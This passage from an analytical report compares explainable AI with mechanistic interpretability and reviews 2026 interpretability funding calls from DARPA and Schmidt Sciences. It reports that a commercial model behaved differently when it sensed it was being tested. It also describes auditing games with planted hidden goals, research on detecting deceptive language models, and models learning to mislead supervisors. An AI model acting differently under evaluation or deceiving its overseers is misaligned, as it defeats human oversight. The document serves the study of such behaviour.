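A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations h as a much longer list f, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

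$$f=\max(0,\;W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

In the basic version, training looks for the values of W and b that minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how badly the copy ĥ matches the original. The second charges a price for every active entry, so raising λ gives fewer active entries and a worse copy. A list of 4,000 activations might become 60,000 entries with about 50 active at a time. Researchers call the entries *features*, and they hope that each stands for one recognisable thing, such as late payments or apologetic language. (In the loan data, by contrast, a feature was an input such as income.)

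Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually give a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have it generate a description, such as "mentions of unpaid bills". Another model then uses only the description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new texts. Researchers accept the description if the predictions correlate well with the actual activations.

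Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method relies on several assumptions, even though nobody tells it which concepts to find. It assumes that concepts are directions, that few of them are active at once, and, in some designs, that an important concept is rarely only weakly active. A feature's label also doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, so researchers still have to change the feature and see what happens.

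### Attribution graphs and the capital of Texas

Attribution graphs combine these ideas to trace how a model arrives at one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, introduced a version for language models and developed it on a model with 18 layers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a replacement for the parts of the model that are hardest to read. A sparse autoencoder copies the activity at one point, whereas this replacement, a *cross-layer transcoder*, learns to produce the same outputs as the original parts from the same inputs, using sparse features as the intermediate step.
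2. Run a prompt and note which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The features and contributions form a graph.
4. Remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.
5. Test the resulting account by changing features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first.

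In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model towards naming a capital city. Both groups then helped activate features that make the model more likely to say "Austin". To test this account, the researchers kept the prompt the same but suppressed the Texas features and substituted the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland.

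| | Original run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| City in the prompt | Dallas | Dallas |
| State represented inside the model | Texas | California |
| Answer | Austin | Sacramento |

This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for this prompt. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used the memorised association as well.

Feature attribution couldn't show the role of "Texas" in this example. SHAP could correctly identify "Dallas" and "capital" as the words that mattered most, but it divides credit only among the words of the prompt, which don't include "Texas".

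Attribution graphs have two serious weaknesses. First, their features belong to the replacement model, which could produce the same outputs as the original in a different way. The swap reduces this worry for the Dallas example, but researchers have to repeat such tests for each new claim. Second, the graphs require a lot of computing. According to Barez and colleagues, training the replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and most methods of this kind explain one token at a time. A page of reasoning about a loan has hundreds of tokens, so it would need hundreds of separate explanations.

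### How the two fields compare

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability research into three strands. The first is building models that people can understand from the start. The second is explaining why a model made a particular decision, and it produced LIME and SHAP. The third, mechanistic interpretability, is working out how a model solves a whole class of problems, including cases it never saw in training. The Dallas graph covers a single prompt, but the researchers who made it were interested in how the model chains facts together.

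Most explainable AI research falls in the first two strands. The table describes typical work in each field, and every row has exceptions.

| | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system's decisions, usually in terms of its inputs | Representations and computations inside a network |
| Audience | Users, affected people and supervisors, though in practice mostly developers | Researchers and developers |
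| Kind of claim | "High debts lowered this score by 10 points" | "The model represents Texas and uses this to answer Austin" |
| Test of success | Agreement with the model's outputs; people's understanding and decisions | Changing the internals has the predicted effect; the method beats simpler ones at a practical task |
| Typical models | Models for tabular data, image classifiers | Language models, and tiny networks trained for experiments |
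| Typical institutions | Universities, defence and public research programmes, companies that must justify decisions | AI developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profit laboratories, universities |

The audience matters more than the table may suggest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) treat "interpretability" and "explainable AI" as names for the same broad effort. Following Chalmers, they divide explanations by audience and class mechanistic interpretability as explanation for scientists. A graph of several hundred features may be exactly what an engineer needs, but it would be as little use to a refused applicant as a printout of the decision trees.

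Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also place mechanistic interpretability inside explainable AI, as a post hoc approach that depends on the particular model. It is still a small part of the academic literature. In the Web of Science database, they found 960 publications from 2024 on interpretable machine learning, and 23 that mentioned both mechanistic interpretability and machine learning. The real number must be higher, because many researchers publish on blogs and others do similar work without using the term.

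Barez and colleagues write that researchers often judge interpretability methods by whether the results look plausible, which was also the problem with saliency maps in explainable AI.

### The dispute over "mechanistic"

The researcher Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, when he was studying image classifiers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were by then under suspicion. The name has since acquired four meanings:

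- *Narrow technical*: research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network.
- *Broad technical*: any research that describes a network's internals.
- *Narrow cultural*: research by people from a particular community, many of whom came to the subject because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI.
- *Broad cultural*: all interpretability research, especially on language models.

For example, a linguist who trained a probe in 2018 to test whether a language model represents grammar was doing mechanistic work in both of the broad senses but neither of the narrow ones.

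The cultural meanings arose because two groups did similar work without much contact. Language-processing researchers had been analysing the insides of neural networks since at least 2016, and had their own workshop by 2018. Olah's former colleagues and others turned from images to language models in 2021. This second group published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and many in the older group didn't see the work there.

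When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the older group complained that they were reinventing known tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a popular guide to the field that classed activation patching as mechanistic. The guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper that it classed as non-mechanistic, but other researchers had used the technique on neural networks in 2020.

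The complaint is largely justified for probes and patching. It is weaker for the circuit that completes "ABABA", because that work explained how two kinds of component interact, while earlier studies had examined single components. Language-processing researchers had learned by 2019 that a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, but the neglect of older work meant that users of sparse autoencoders had to learn much the same lesson again several years later.

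Many in the older group have since adopted the label themselves, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to the attraction of students and grants.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to settle the matter with a definition based on what researchers are trying to produce. An explanation counts as mechanistic if it meets four conditions, which the Dallas case illustrates:

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself, rather than a larger product built around it. The researchers explained Claude 3.5 Haiku's next word.
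- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than convenient fictions. The Texas features should correspond to actual activity.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows the chain of causes from input to output without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: an experiment could prove it wrong. If the answer had stayed "Austin" after the swap, the account would have been in trouble.

This definition is clearer than one based on community, but hardly any published work fully satisfies it. The Dallas graph leaves out weak connections, so its chain has gaps. The circuit for "ABABA" doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern. The four conditions work better as a description of the field's goal than as a test of which work belongs to it.

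The model-level condition also limits what the field can explain. If the bank's software looks up a credit report, gets an assessment from the language model and then applies a fixed rule, even a perfect account of the language model might not explain the refusal.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even when an explanation of a network is complete, others may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for the researchers to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first check is true. Or it could check whether only the first input is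 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check is true.

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods reach the same answers through different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network should reveal which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues tried the field's two main strategies.

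The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods of computing XOR and searching the network for places where the steps of each might occur. They counted a match only if changing a step in the method always had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. They found matches for both methods, 159 in total.

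As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation.

These are toy networks, and when a function has only four possible inputs, an experimenter has few chances to catch a wrong explanation. When the researchers trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four functions. A network that does many things might therefore allow fewer explanations of each. But size alone doesn't seem to help. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should show why.

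Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a partial answer by distinguishing *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. They argue that every network has one ideal explanation, and that explanatorily faithful explanations match it. The first strategy in the XOR experiment judged circuits by outputs alone, so it is less surprising that it found 85. But the second strategy did compare intermediate steps, and it still couldn't distinguish between two methods.

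Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be a single answer. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. Their argument is a good reply to one known puzzle about sparse autoencoders, where a larger autoencoder splits a feature such as "debt" into narrower ones such as "mortgages" and "card debt". The broad and narrow descriptions can both be true. The argument doesn't help with XOR, where the rival accounts are at the same level and conflict over what the network computes.

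Méloux and colleagues mention the more practical option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the model. That is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to stop the model from using the district needs a change that works, and may not care whether a rival explanation would have led to the same change. But this would matter to a supervisor who wants to know whether the district was the reason for a refusal.

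### Sparse autoencoders lose to simple probes

By 2024, sparse autoencoders were the field's most fashionable tool. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the detector's training data. One might expect a detector that uses a few meaningful features to do well on these, since it should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training examples.

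It did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. The team described linear probes as very good and needing little compute, and reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

One member of the team said this was only one of several reasons. Attempts to use sparse autoencoders for other tasks, such as making a model forget something, had also failed. The features had known defects, including missing concepts, and the few practical successes seemed contrived. If the method were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for it should not have been so hard.

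Another group compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoders with logistic regression across many datasets and several difficult conditions. Logistic regression did better on average in every condition. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the group complained that few earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders with standard alternatives. Most had instead measured how well the autoencoder copied the activations.

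That measure can be very misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs tested reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activity in ways that matter. But nobody knows a language model's true features, so reproducing its activity accurately doesn't show that an autoencoder has found them.

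A linear probe also reads a model's activations, and it performed better, so these results don't count against looking inside models. The more ambitious approach, which first decomposes the activity into meaningful parts and then uses those parts, performed worse. Sparse autoencoders may still be the better choice when researchers don't know what they are looking for, since a probe needs labelled examples of the thing it detects.

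### Pragmatists and their critics

Later in 2025, Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, and colleagues argued for what they call *pragmatic interpretability*. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose tasks that stand in for problems expected with future, more powerful AI, and use whatever method works best, including asking the model or changing the prompt. They don't need to understand the network fully.

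One such task is an auditing game. Researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and teams that don't know the goal try to discover it with different tools. The game has a right answer, which makes it a better test of a tool than asking whether its output looks sensible.

Developers already use this kind of interpretability to assess models before release. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved differently when it saw signs that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test was then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The researchers responded with a *steering vector*, which takes two steps to make and use:

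$$v=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Researchers record a model's average activations on texts with and without some property, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding a positive multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it runs strengthens the property, and adding a negative multiple weakens it. Anthropic's researchers used this method to weaken a model's awareness of being tested, which let them see more of how it would behave without that awareness.

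They did this without explaining how the model recognises a test, which is both the strength and the risk of the pragmatic approach. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them, and that they give no sign when they fail. If the vector had only partly removed the model's awareness, or had disturbed something else, the test results would have looked just as informative. Developers therefore need separate evidence that the intervention did what they intended.

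Also in 2025, Leo Gao defended what he calls *ambitious interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks completely. He mainly argues that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden danger. Barez and colleagues give a supporting hypothetical example in which researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, but one could still exist in the other 70 per cent. A tool that is useful on today's models might also fail on a future model whose dangerous behaviour looks nothing like the examples used to build the tool.

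Gao accepts that current tools fall far short. He proposes that researchers measure how well their explanations hold up, starting with lenient tests and moving to stricter ones as the methods improve. One strict test is to remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check that the model still performs as well. Some researchers on this side also try to make the task easier by training language models in which most connections between neurons are zero, so fewer parts interact. This resembles Rudin's preference for interpretable models, though the result is still a neural network that needs expert analysis.

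The argument about hidden dangers is sound, but it only shows how valuable complete understanding would be. Most detailed results so far come from small models or narrow behaviours, and even there, researchers keep revising their explanations. In an example from Barez and colleagues, one group explained in 2023 how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra, a second group found that explanation incomplete in 2024 and offered its own, and a third found both incomplete in 2025.

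*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* takes a middle position. It describes continued research on a more ambitious version of sparse autoencoders as reasonable, as long as nobody mistakes that research for evidence that the current ones work well.

By mid-2026, Barez and colleagues counted six research programmes: the pragmatic and ambitious ones, two that study how abilities form during training, one that trains models to report on their own internals, and one that automates the analysis. Their survey covers many techniques for monitoring and editing models, but they write that the assumption behind much of this work, that understanding a model makes it safer, is "in fact largely untested".

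The comparisons that exist often favour simpler methods. In many settings, prompting changes a model's behaviour more effectively than intervening on its activations. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment with AI agents that investigate other models. Agents with a tool that answers questions about a model's activations in plain language had no clear advantage over agents that only asked the model questions.

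## What do funders of interpretability now pay for?

American funders opened two calls for interpretability research in 2026, and both focus on how AI systems go wrong. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) want research that helps military and intelligence staff foresee failures and find their causes. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, wants methods for detecting when language models deceive people. Neither call is aimed at explaining ordinary decisions, such as a refused loan.

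### The White House's request

DARPA's programme goes back to the AI Action Plan, a set of 103 recommendations that the White House published in July 2025. Most of them concern faster AI development, infrastructure and foreign policy, but one passage is about interpretability (archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In it, the White House wrote that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and argued that this makes AI systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and that the next national research plan give these subjects priority. It also recommended a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and transparency, among other things.

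The argument starts with a missing explanation and ends with a need for prediction, which are different problems. The bank could learn from test results that its model makes more mistakes with self-employed applicants and still be unable to explain any individual score. A faithful explanation of one refusal may not help it predict the next. A programme based on this passage could fund work on either problem, and DARPA has since favoured prediction.

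The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, makes a similar case in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It cites a national commission's warning that leaders will not adopt AI systems they perceive as unpredictable. In its comments on the Action Plan, the federation asks for standard benchmarks and user-centred research under "explainability", and for agreements with companies and research organisations to probe critical systems for weaknesses under "interpretability". The White House used only the term "interpretability" for its research programme.

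Raj Korpan raised an early objection about money in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, writing that the administration was "gutting" NSF while relying on it to invest in interpretable AI, among many other tasks.

### What DARPA means by interpretability

DARPA and NSF launched the AI Forge programme in June 2026, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. In January they had held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges, five on interpretability and the rest on AI control and adversarial robustness. NSF says the partners will revisit the list every six months.

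DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that sets out the challenges, defines interpretability as the science of helping people understand how AI systems behave, what they decide and what effects they have. This is much broader than mechanistic interpretability. It doesn't require anyone to look inside a model, and it would serve almost as well as a definition of explainable AI.

Unlike in its earlier programme, DARPA now aims to go beyond explanations "in routine settings" to what it calls operational interpretability, meaning methods that help staff anticipate failures, judge a model's uncertainty and oversee it on a mission. DARPA doesn't define a routine setting, but a bank's loan decisions would presumably count. In a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Matthew Marge, who manages the new programme, summed up its objective as "enabling actionable understanding".

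The five interpretability challenges in the first cycle were:

- *Causal diagnostics.* DARPA complains that many current methods only show that a feature mattered. It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, so that operators can predict and audit a model. A second use would be to extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data, much as China's NSFC hopes to do.
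- *Failures after many steps.* Suppose an AI agent that orders spare parts misreads a unit on its second day and sends the wrong parts on its twentieth. DARPA wants tools that can trace such a failure to its cause *without* access to the model's internals, and that keep records good enough to establish who or what was responsible.
- *Automated explanations.* Experts can't analyse every model by hand, so DARPA wants systems that produce explanations suited to each user's role, for text, images, sound and other sensor data. It warns that automation could generate "fluent but unfaithful narratives", and therefore requires continuous checking.
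- *AI agents.* Here the question is why a system took a whole sequence of actions. An answer has to cover how the agent formed its goals, planned, used tools and updated its memory.
- *AI scientists.* DARPA asks how people can evaluate the results of systems that know more than they do, particularly when no correct answer is available yet.

The third challenge is closest to DARPA's 2016 XAI programme, which left room for unfaithful explanations. DARPA now treats them as a danger to check for, but it wants researchers to prove their methods on "mission-relevant benchmarks" and doesn't ask for user studies in any of the five challenges. A benchmark can show that a tool predicts failures, but an operator may still misread or ignore the tool's warning, as most of the clinicians in Jabbour's trial seem to have done with the heatmaps.

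The fifth challenge has little to do with interpretability, because someone can check an AI system's proof or repeat its experiment without knowing how the system came up with either.

DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That is plausible for work on military operations, but less convincing for causal analysis of model internals, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have studied for years. Companies also helped choose the challenges, and DARPA tells them that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. A government should be wary of letting companies influence how their own products will be checked, although it would struggle to write a realistic list of challenges without their expertise.

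### Money, rules and awards

AI Forge pays for short projects led by American universities. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from June, describes plans for several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. Nearly 130 institutions replied.

The first cycle was more modest. Each project could cost at most $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website. That is within the yearly range DARPA planned for each XAI team in 2016, but those teams had about four years. Each university could submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. The organisers invite selected teams to present at a "Pitch Day", and a governing council chooses the winners, who have 12 months to produce and demonstrate results. DARPA prefers open-source licences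 for the results, so other researchers should be able to use them.

A year is enough to test an existing method on a new problem, but it is short for a team that needs to invent a method, recruit intelligence analysts and test whether the method helps them. Teams can apply again in later cycles, but they must fit their work to the challenges DARPA has chosen by then.

Access to models could be another obstacle. DARPA promises researchers access to leading companies' models and computing power. In the first cycle it provided this through the cloud, and applicants estimated how many "model credits" they would need. Ordinary credits let a researcher send prompts to a model and read its answers, but they don't normally give access to its activations, which are needed to train a probe or swap activity between two runs. Unless companies grant special access, teams working on the causal challenge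 may have to use models whose weights are public and hope that their findings also hold for the companies' models.

It isn't clear that anyone has received money yet. GovSignals' page showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects in August 2026. Its *AI Forge Research Forum* describes the first cycle as closed, but DARPA lists no awards on its programme page. Such slow progress is common among the plan's 103 recommendations. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted seven as completed by late August and 54 as partly implemented, mostly on the evidence of announcements, calls and similar documents.

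### A narrower second cycle

DARPA has already changed the list for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists only two challenges under interpretability, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The guiding question is whether people can detect failures early enough to act, and then work out what caused them and how to correct them. The challenge on AI scientists seems to have moved to a new fourth area, AI assurance, where it fits better.

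The headings don't show how much of the old content they still cover. A team could probably still propose work on agents or on failures after many steps. Explanations suited to each user's role no longer have their own heading, so the part of the programme closest to explainable AI has become less visible after only one cycle.

Correcting errors, however, has become more important. In 2016, DARPA said users should be able to find out how to correct an error, but treated this as extra credit. Correction is now part of the question that defines the whole interpretability area. This is an improvement, because knowing why an agent keeps ordering the wrong parts is of little use to an operator if nobody can stop it.

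### Schmidt Sciences: catching deception

Schmidt Sciences opened its pilot call in spring 2026, with a deadline of 26 May. It offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, and says that good results may lead to a much larger investment. Researchers at universities, institutes and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. Overheads may not exceed 10 per cent, so a grant of $1 million leaves at least $900,000 for research. AI Forge's maximum grant of $1.5 million would leave a similar amount, about $940,000, at a university that adds 60 per cent to research costs for overheads, but it has to be spent in a year.

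Schmidt Sciences funds interpretability research that targets deception. It considers a model deceptive when the model's words or actions conflict with what it "internally represents to be true" or with the action it represents as best. Its examples include stating known falsehoods, leaving out information the user needs, claiming too much confidence, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, and tampering with evidence.

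Suppose the bank's language model refuses an applicant because of their district, then writes a letter giving their debts as the reason. If the model represents the district as the real reason, the letter is deceptive under this definition. But the part of the model that writes the letter may have no information about why the model refused, and may produce a reason that sounds normal for a bank. The letter would then be unfaithful but not deceptive, and a perfect lie detector would not flag it, even though the applicant is still misinformed. A project could therefore fully meet Schmidt Sciences' standard and leave many false explanations undetected.

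The definition also makes success hard to verify. To test a detector, researchers need cases in which they know what the model represents, but finding that out is the problem they are trying to solve. One solution is to plant the deception. Schmidt Sciences' programme page, *AI Interpretability*, describes a competition between "red" and "blue" teams in which the blue teams must reveal deceptive behaviours they don't know about in advance. As in the auditing games described earlier, planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find.

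### The demand to beat simpler methods

Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform black-box baselines, which have no access to a model's weights. One such baseline might be a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the first one is lying. No earlier call in this comparison includes this demand. It addresses the field's main embarrassment, which is that elaborate methods often do no better than simple ones.

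In a hypothetical test, researchers collect 1,000 letters from the bank's model and know that 100 of them are deceptive. They set each detector so that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 honest letters, which is 45 false alarms.

| Detector | What it uses | Deceptive letters caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language model | The application and the letter | 60 of 100 | 45 |
| Probe | The first model's activations | 75 of 100 | 45 |

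Looking inside the model let the bank catch 15 more letters. If the probe had also caught 60, the bank would not have needed to look inside. The false alarm rates must be equal because any detector can catch more lies by flagging more letters.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour through its internals. The funder is especially interested in steering methods that outperform both prompting and ordinary further training. It also welcomes negative results showing that black-box training consistently outperforms interpretability-based methods. Funding such negative results is unusual. It is also sensible, because researchers have a motive to publish comparisons that favour their own methods, and funding the opposite result makes the evidence more trustworthy.

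Schmidt Sciences calls supervised probing the best current way to detect deception, but concedes that no existing detector works for every kind. It excludes interpretability methods "without a clear application to studying deceptive behaviors". Its example is research on training objectives for sparse autoencoders that doesn't measure their effect on monitoring or steering. Teams may still propose a sparse autoencoder if they test whether it helps detect or prevent deception.

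The exclusions also cover work that uses transparent model reasoning to improve people's cooperation with AI, unless the project assesses the effect on deception. Improving that cooperation was nearly the whole purpose of DARPA's XAI programme. A project to help loan officers understand a model's reasoning would be out of scope, but they could be given a dashboard that warns them when the model is being untruthful, and that work would be welcome.

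### Other money for interpretability

Schmidt Sciences planned to choose the winners of this call in the summer of 2026. Two awards on related subjects, announced earlier that year, give some idea of what it supports. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Shi Feng received money from Schmidt Sciences and $820,000 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Feng studies when and how models learn to mislead the people who supervise them. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 to investigate whether language models, like people, reason towards conclusions they favour.

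Caliskan's grant comes from a sister programme, the Science of Trustworthy AI, which has more money per project. For its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another. The programme's agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, covers evaluation, oversight and groups of interacting agents, but several of its questions are about interpretability. One is when changing a model's features or circuits has advantages over training its behaviour directly. Another is whether researchers can detect inside a model that it has learned a substitute for the intended goal, such as pleasing users instead of helping them. Researchers with expensive interpretability projects might therefore do better applying to this programme than to the interpretability one.

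Public funders also support the field under other headings. NSF has paid for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service that lets academics inspect and change the internals of large open models. This could ease the access problem in AI Forge, though only for models whose weights are available. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project invites research from several fields, including interpretability, on keeping advanced AI safe.

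AI companies do a large part of the research themselves. Anthropic developed attribution graphs for its own commercial models, and Google DeepMind ran the comparison that led it to reduce its work on sparse autoencoders. Specialised firms such as Goodfire also develop mechanistic interpretability techniques, and Goodfire has applied its techniques with biomedical organisations. Its chief scientist helped write *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the White House. A company can give its own staff full access to its best models, which a university cannot buy with a grant of this size.

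### The calls side by side

The table puts the two new calls next to the earlier ones. "Object" is what researchers are supposed to explain or examine.

| Call | Label | Intended user | Object | Test of success | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2016 | Explainable AI | Analysts and operators | Decisions of a learning system | Users understand the system and perform better | About $0.8–2 million per team a year |
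| CHIST-ERA, 2019 | Explainable AI | People with different levels of knowledge, including those affected | Decisions, from data collection onwards | Human and technical measures, largely left to applicants | About €16 million for two topics |
| Horizon Europe, 2024 | Explainable and robust AI | Users of AI products | How a system reached a conclusion | Indicators proposed by the applicants | €7.5 million per project |
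| NSFC, 2026 | Explainable (or interpretable) and general AI | Mostly scientists and developers | Learning itself, and natural phenomena | Technical targets for each direction | RMB 22–30 million for about nine grants |
| DARPA's CLARA, 2026 | Assurance, with "strong explainability" | People who check a system's conclusions | Chains of logical reasoning | Every output has a proof, with no more errors than before | Up to $2 million per team |
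| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Interpretability | Developers, people who monitor models, and some end users | Deception in language models | Tools beat methods without access to weights | $0.3–1 million per project |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Interpretability | Military and intelligence staff | Failures of advanced models and agents | Benchmarks based on missions | $0.75–3 million or more planned; $1.5 million limit in the first cycle |

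Whether a programme is labelled "explainable AI" or "interpretability" is a poor guide to what it funds. DARPA's 2016 programme and AI Forge use different labels but are meant for similar users, and a method that needs no access to a model's internals could fit either. AI Forge and Schmidt Sciences both use the label "interpretability", but only Schmidt Sciences requires applicants to show that access to internals was worth having. People affected by decisions are prominent in CHIST-ERA's call but are not the main audience for either of the new interpretability calls.

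What researchers are funded to study has changed more clearly. The earlier European and American calls were about reasons for a system's decisions, good or bad. The new American calls are about finding suspected problems in a system. This is probably because the systems themselves have changed, since an agent that acts for weeks can do damage that a model that only scores applications cannot. The new focus also makes success easier to measure, because researchers can check whether a predicted failure happens, but they still disagree about what makes an explanation good.

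### Who would fund a better sparse autoencoder?

A hypothetical university team has designed a new sparse autoencoder for an open language model. It reconstructs the model's activations as accurately as existing designs while using half as many active features, and people find the features easier to label. The team wants $900,000 over two years to apply it to a larger model. No funder has assessed this proposal, so what follows is only the author's reading of the calls for proposals.

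*DARPA in 2016* would have been fairly receptive to the autoencoder. Its "deep explanation" strategy called for features that people recognise, and it funded related work at Raytheon BBN. But besides the autoencoder, the team would have needed an interface that shows the features to an analyst, and experiments to find out whether analysts make better decisions with them.

*CHIST-ERA*'s decision is harder to predict. It funded INFORM, a project on the interpretability of neural networks, and it accepted methods for existing systems. Its evaluators would have wanted to know who benefits from the features, and the team can't answer that without choosing a use. The proposal would have looked like a tool for other researchers. It might have been competitive with partners in two more countries and a medical application.

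*NSFC* has no obvious place for the team's autoencoder project in 2026. The nearest funding direction is scaling laws, where an autoencoder might help show how a model's internal features change as it grows, but the autoencoder would then be a minor part of a different project. The 2025 guide would have suited the team better because it included research on how large models reason.

Schmidt Sciences would reject the proposal because it describes almost exactly the work that the call excludes. The team could become eligible by testing whether its features reveal deception. Strictly, it would only have to beat methods that lack access to the model's weights, so it would not have to beat a linear probe, which uses the model's internals. But the funder calls probes the best current method, so a reviewer would be right to ask for that comparison too, and sparse autoencoders have tended to do worse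 than probes.

The team's project would have been a possible but weak fit for the first cycle of *AI Forge*, under the challenge on causal diagnostics. Copying activations accurately doesn't show what causes a model's behaviour, so the team would have had to change features and show that operators could predict the behaviour from the results. The second cycle is stricter, because the team would need to use the features to warn of a failure or establish its cause. It would also have to finish in one year instead of two and persuade its university to choose the project as its only submission.

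Both new funders would therefore push the team towards a practical test, ideally on a task where nobody has the labelled examples that a probe needs. The team could ask another group to train a hidden deceptive behaviour into a model, then see whether people find it more often with the autoencoder than by questioning the model. The result is far from certain, because a different tool for reading activations gave AI agents no clear advantage in a similar task. Even so, $900,000 would be better spent on this test than on making the autoencoder copy activations slightly more accurately.

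## Can this research supply the transparency that is asked for?

Legislators, regulators and funders ask for at least four kinds of transparency, and explanation research is much closer to supplying some of them than others.

| Who needs it | What would satisfy them | What comes closest now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused loan applicant | The true main reasons, and a way to contest them | A points score, or a tested counterfactual with a list of the data used | An independent check that the bank hasn't left out an awkward reason |
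| A loan officer or other operator | Warning of when the system is likely to be wrong | Error rates for different kinds of case, and records of what the system did | Evidence that the warnings change what operators do |
| A supervisor | Evidence about all the bank's decisions | Direct tests of the model on many applications | Enough access to catch a bank that manipulates the tests |
| Anyone who relies on a general-purpose language model | Grounds for believing that it has no hidden dangerous behaviour | Behavioural tests, plus probes where the developer allows them | A method that can show that something is absent |

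### When the bank chooses the explanation

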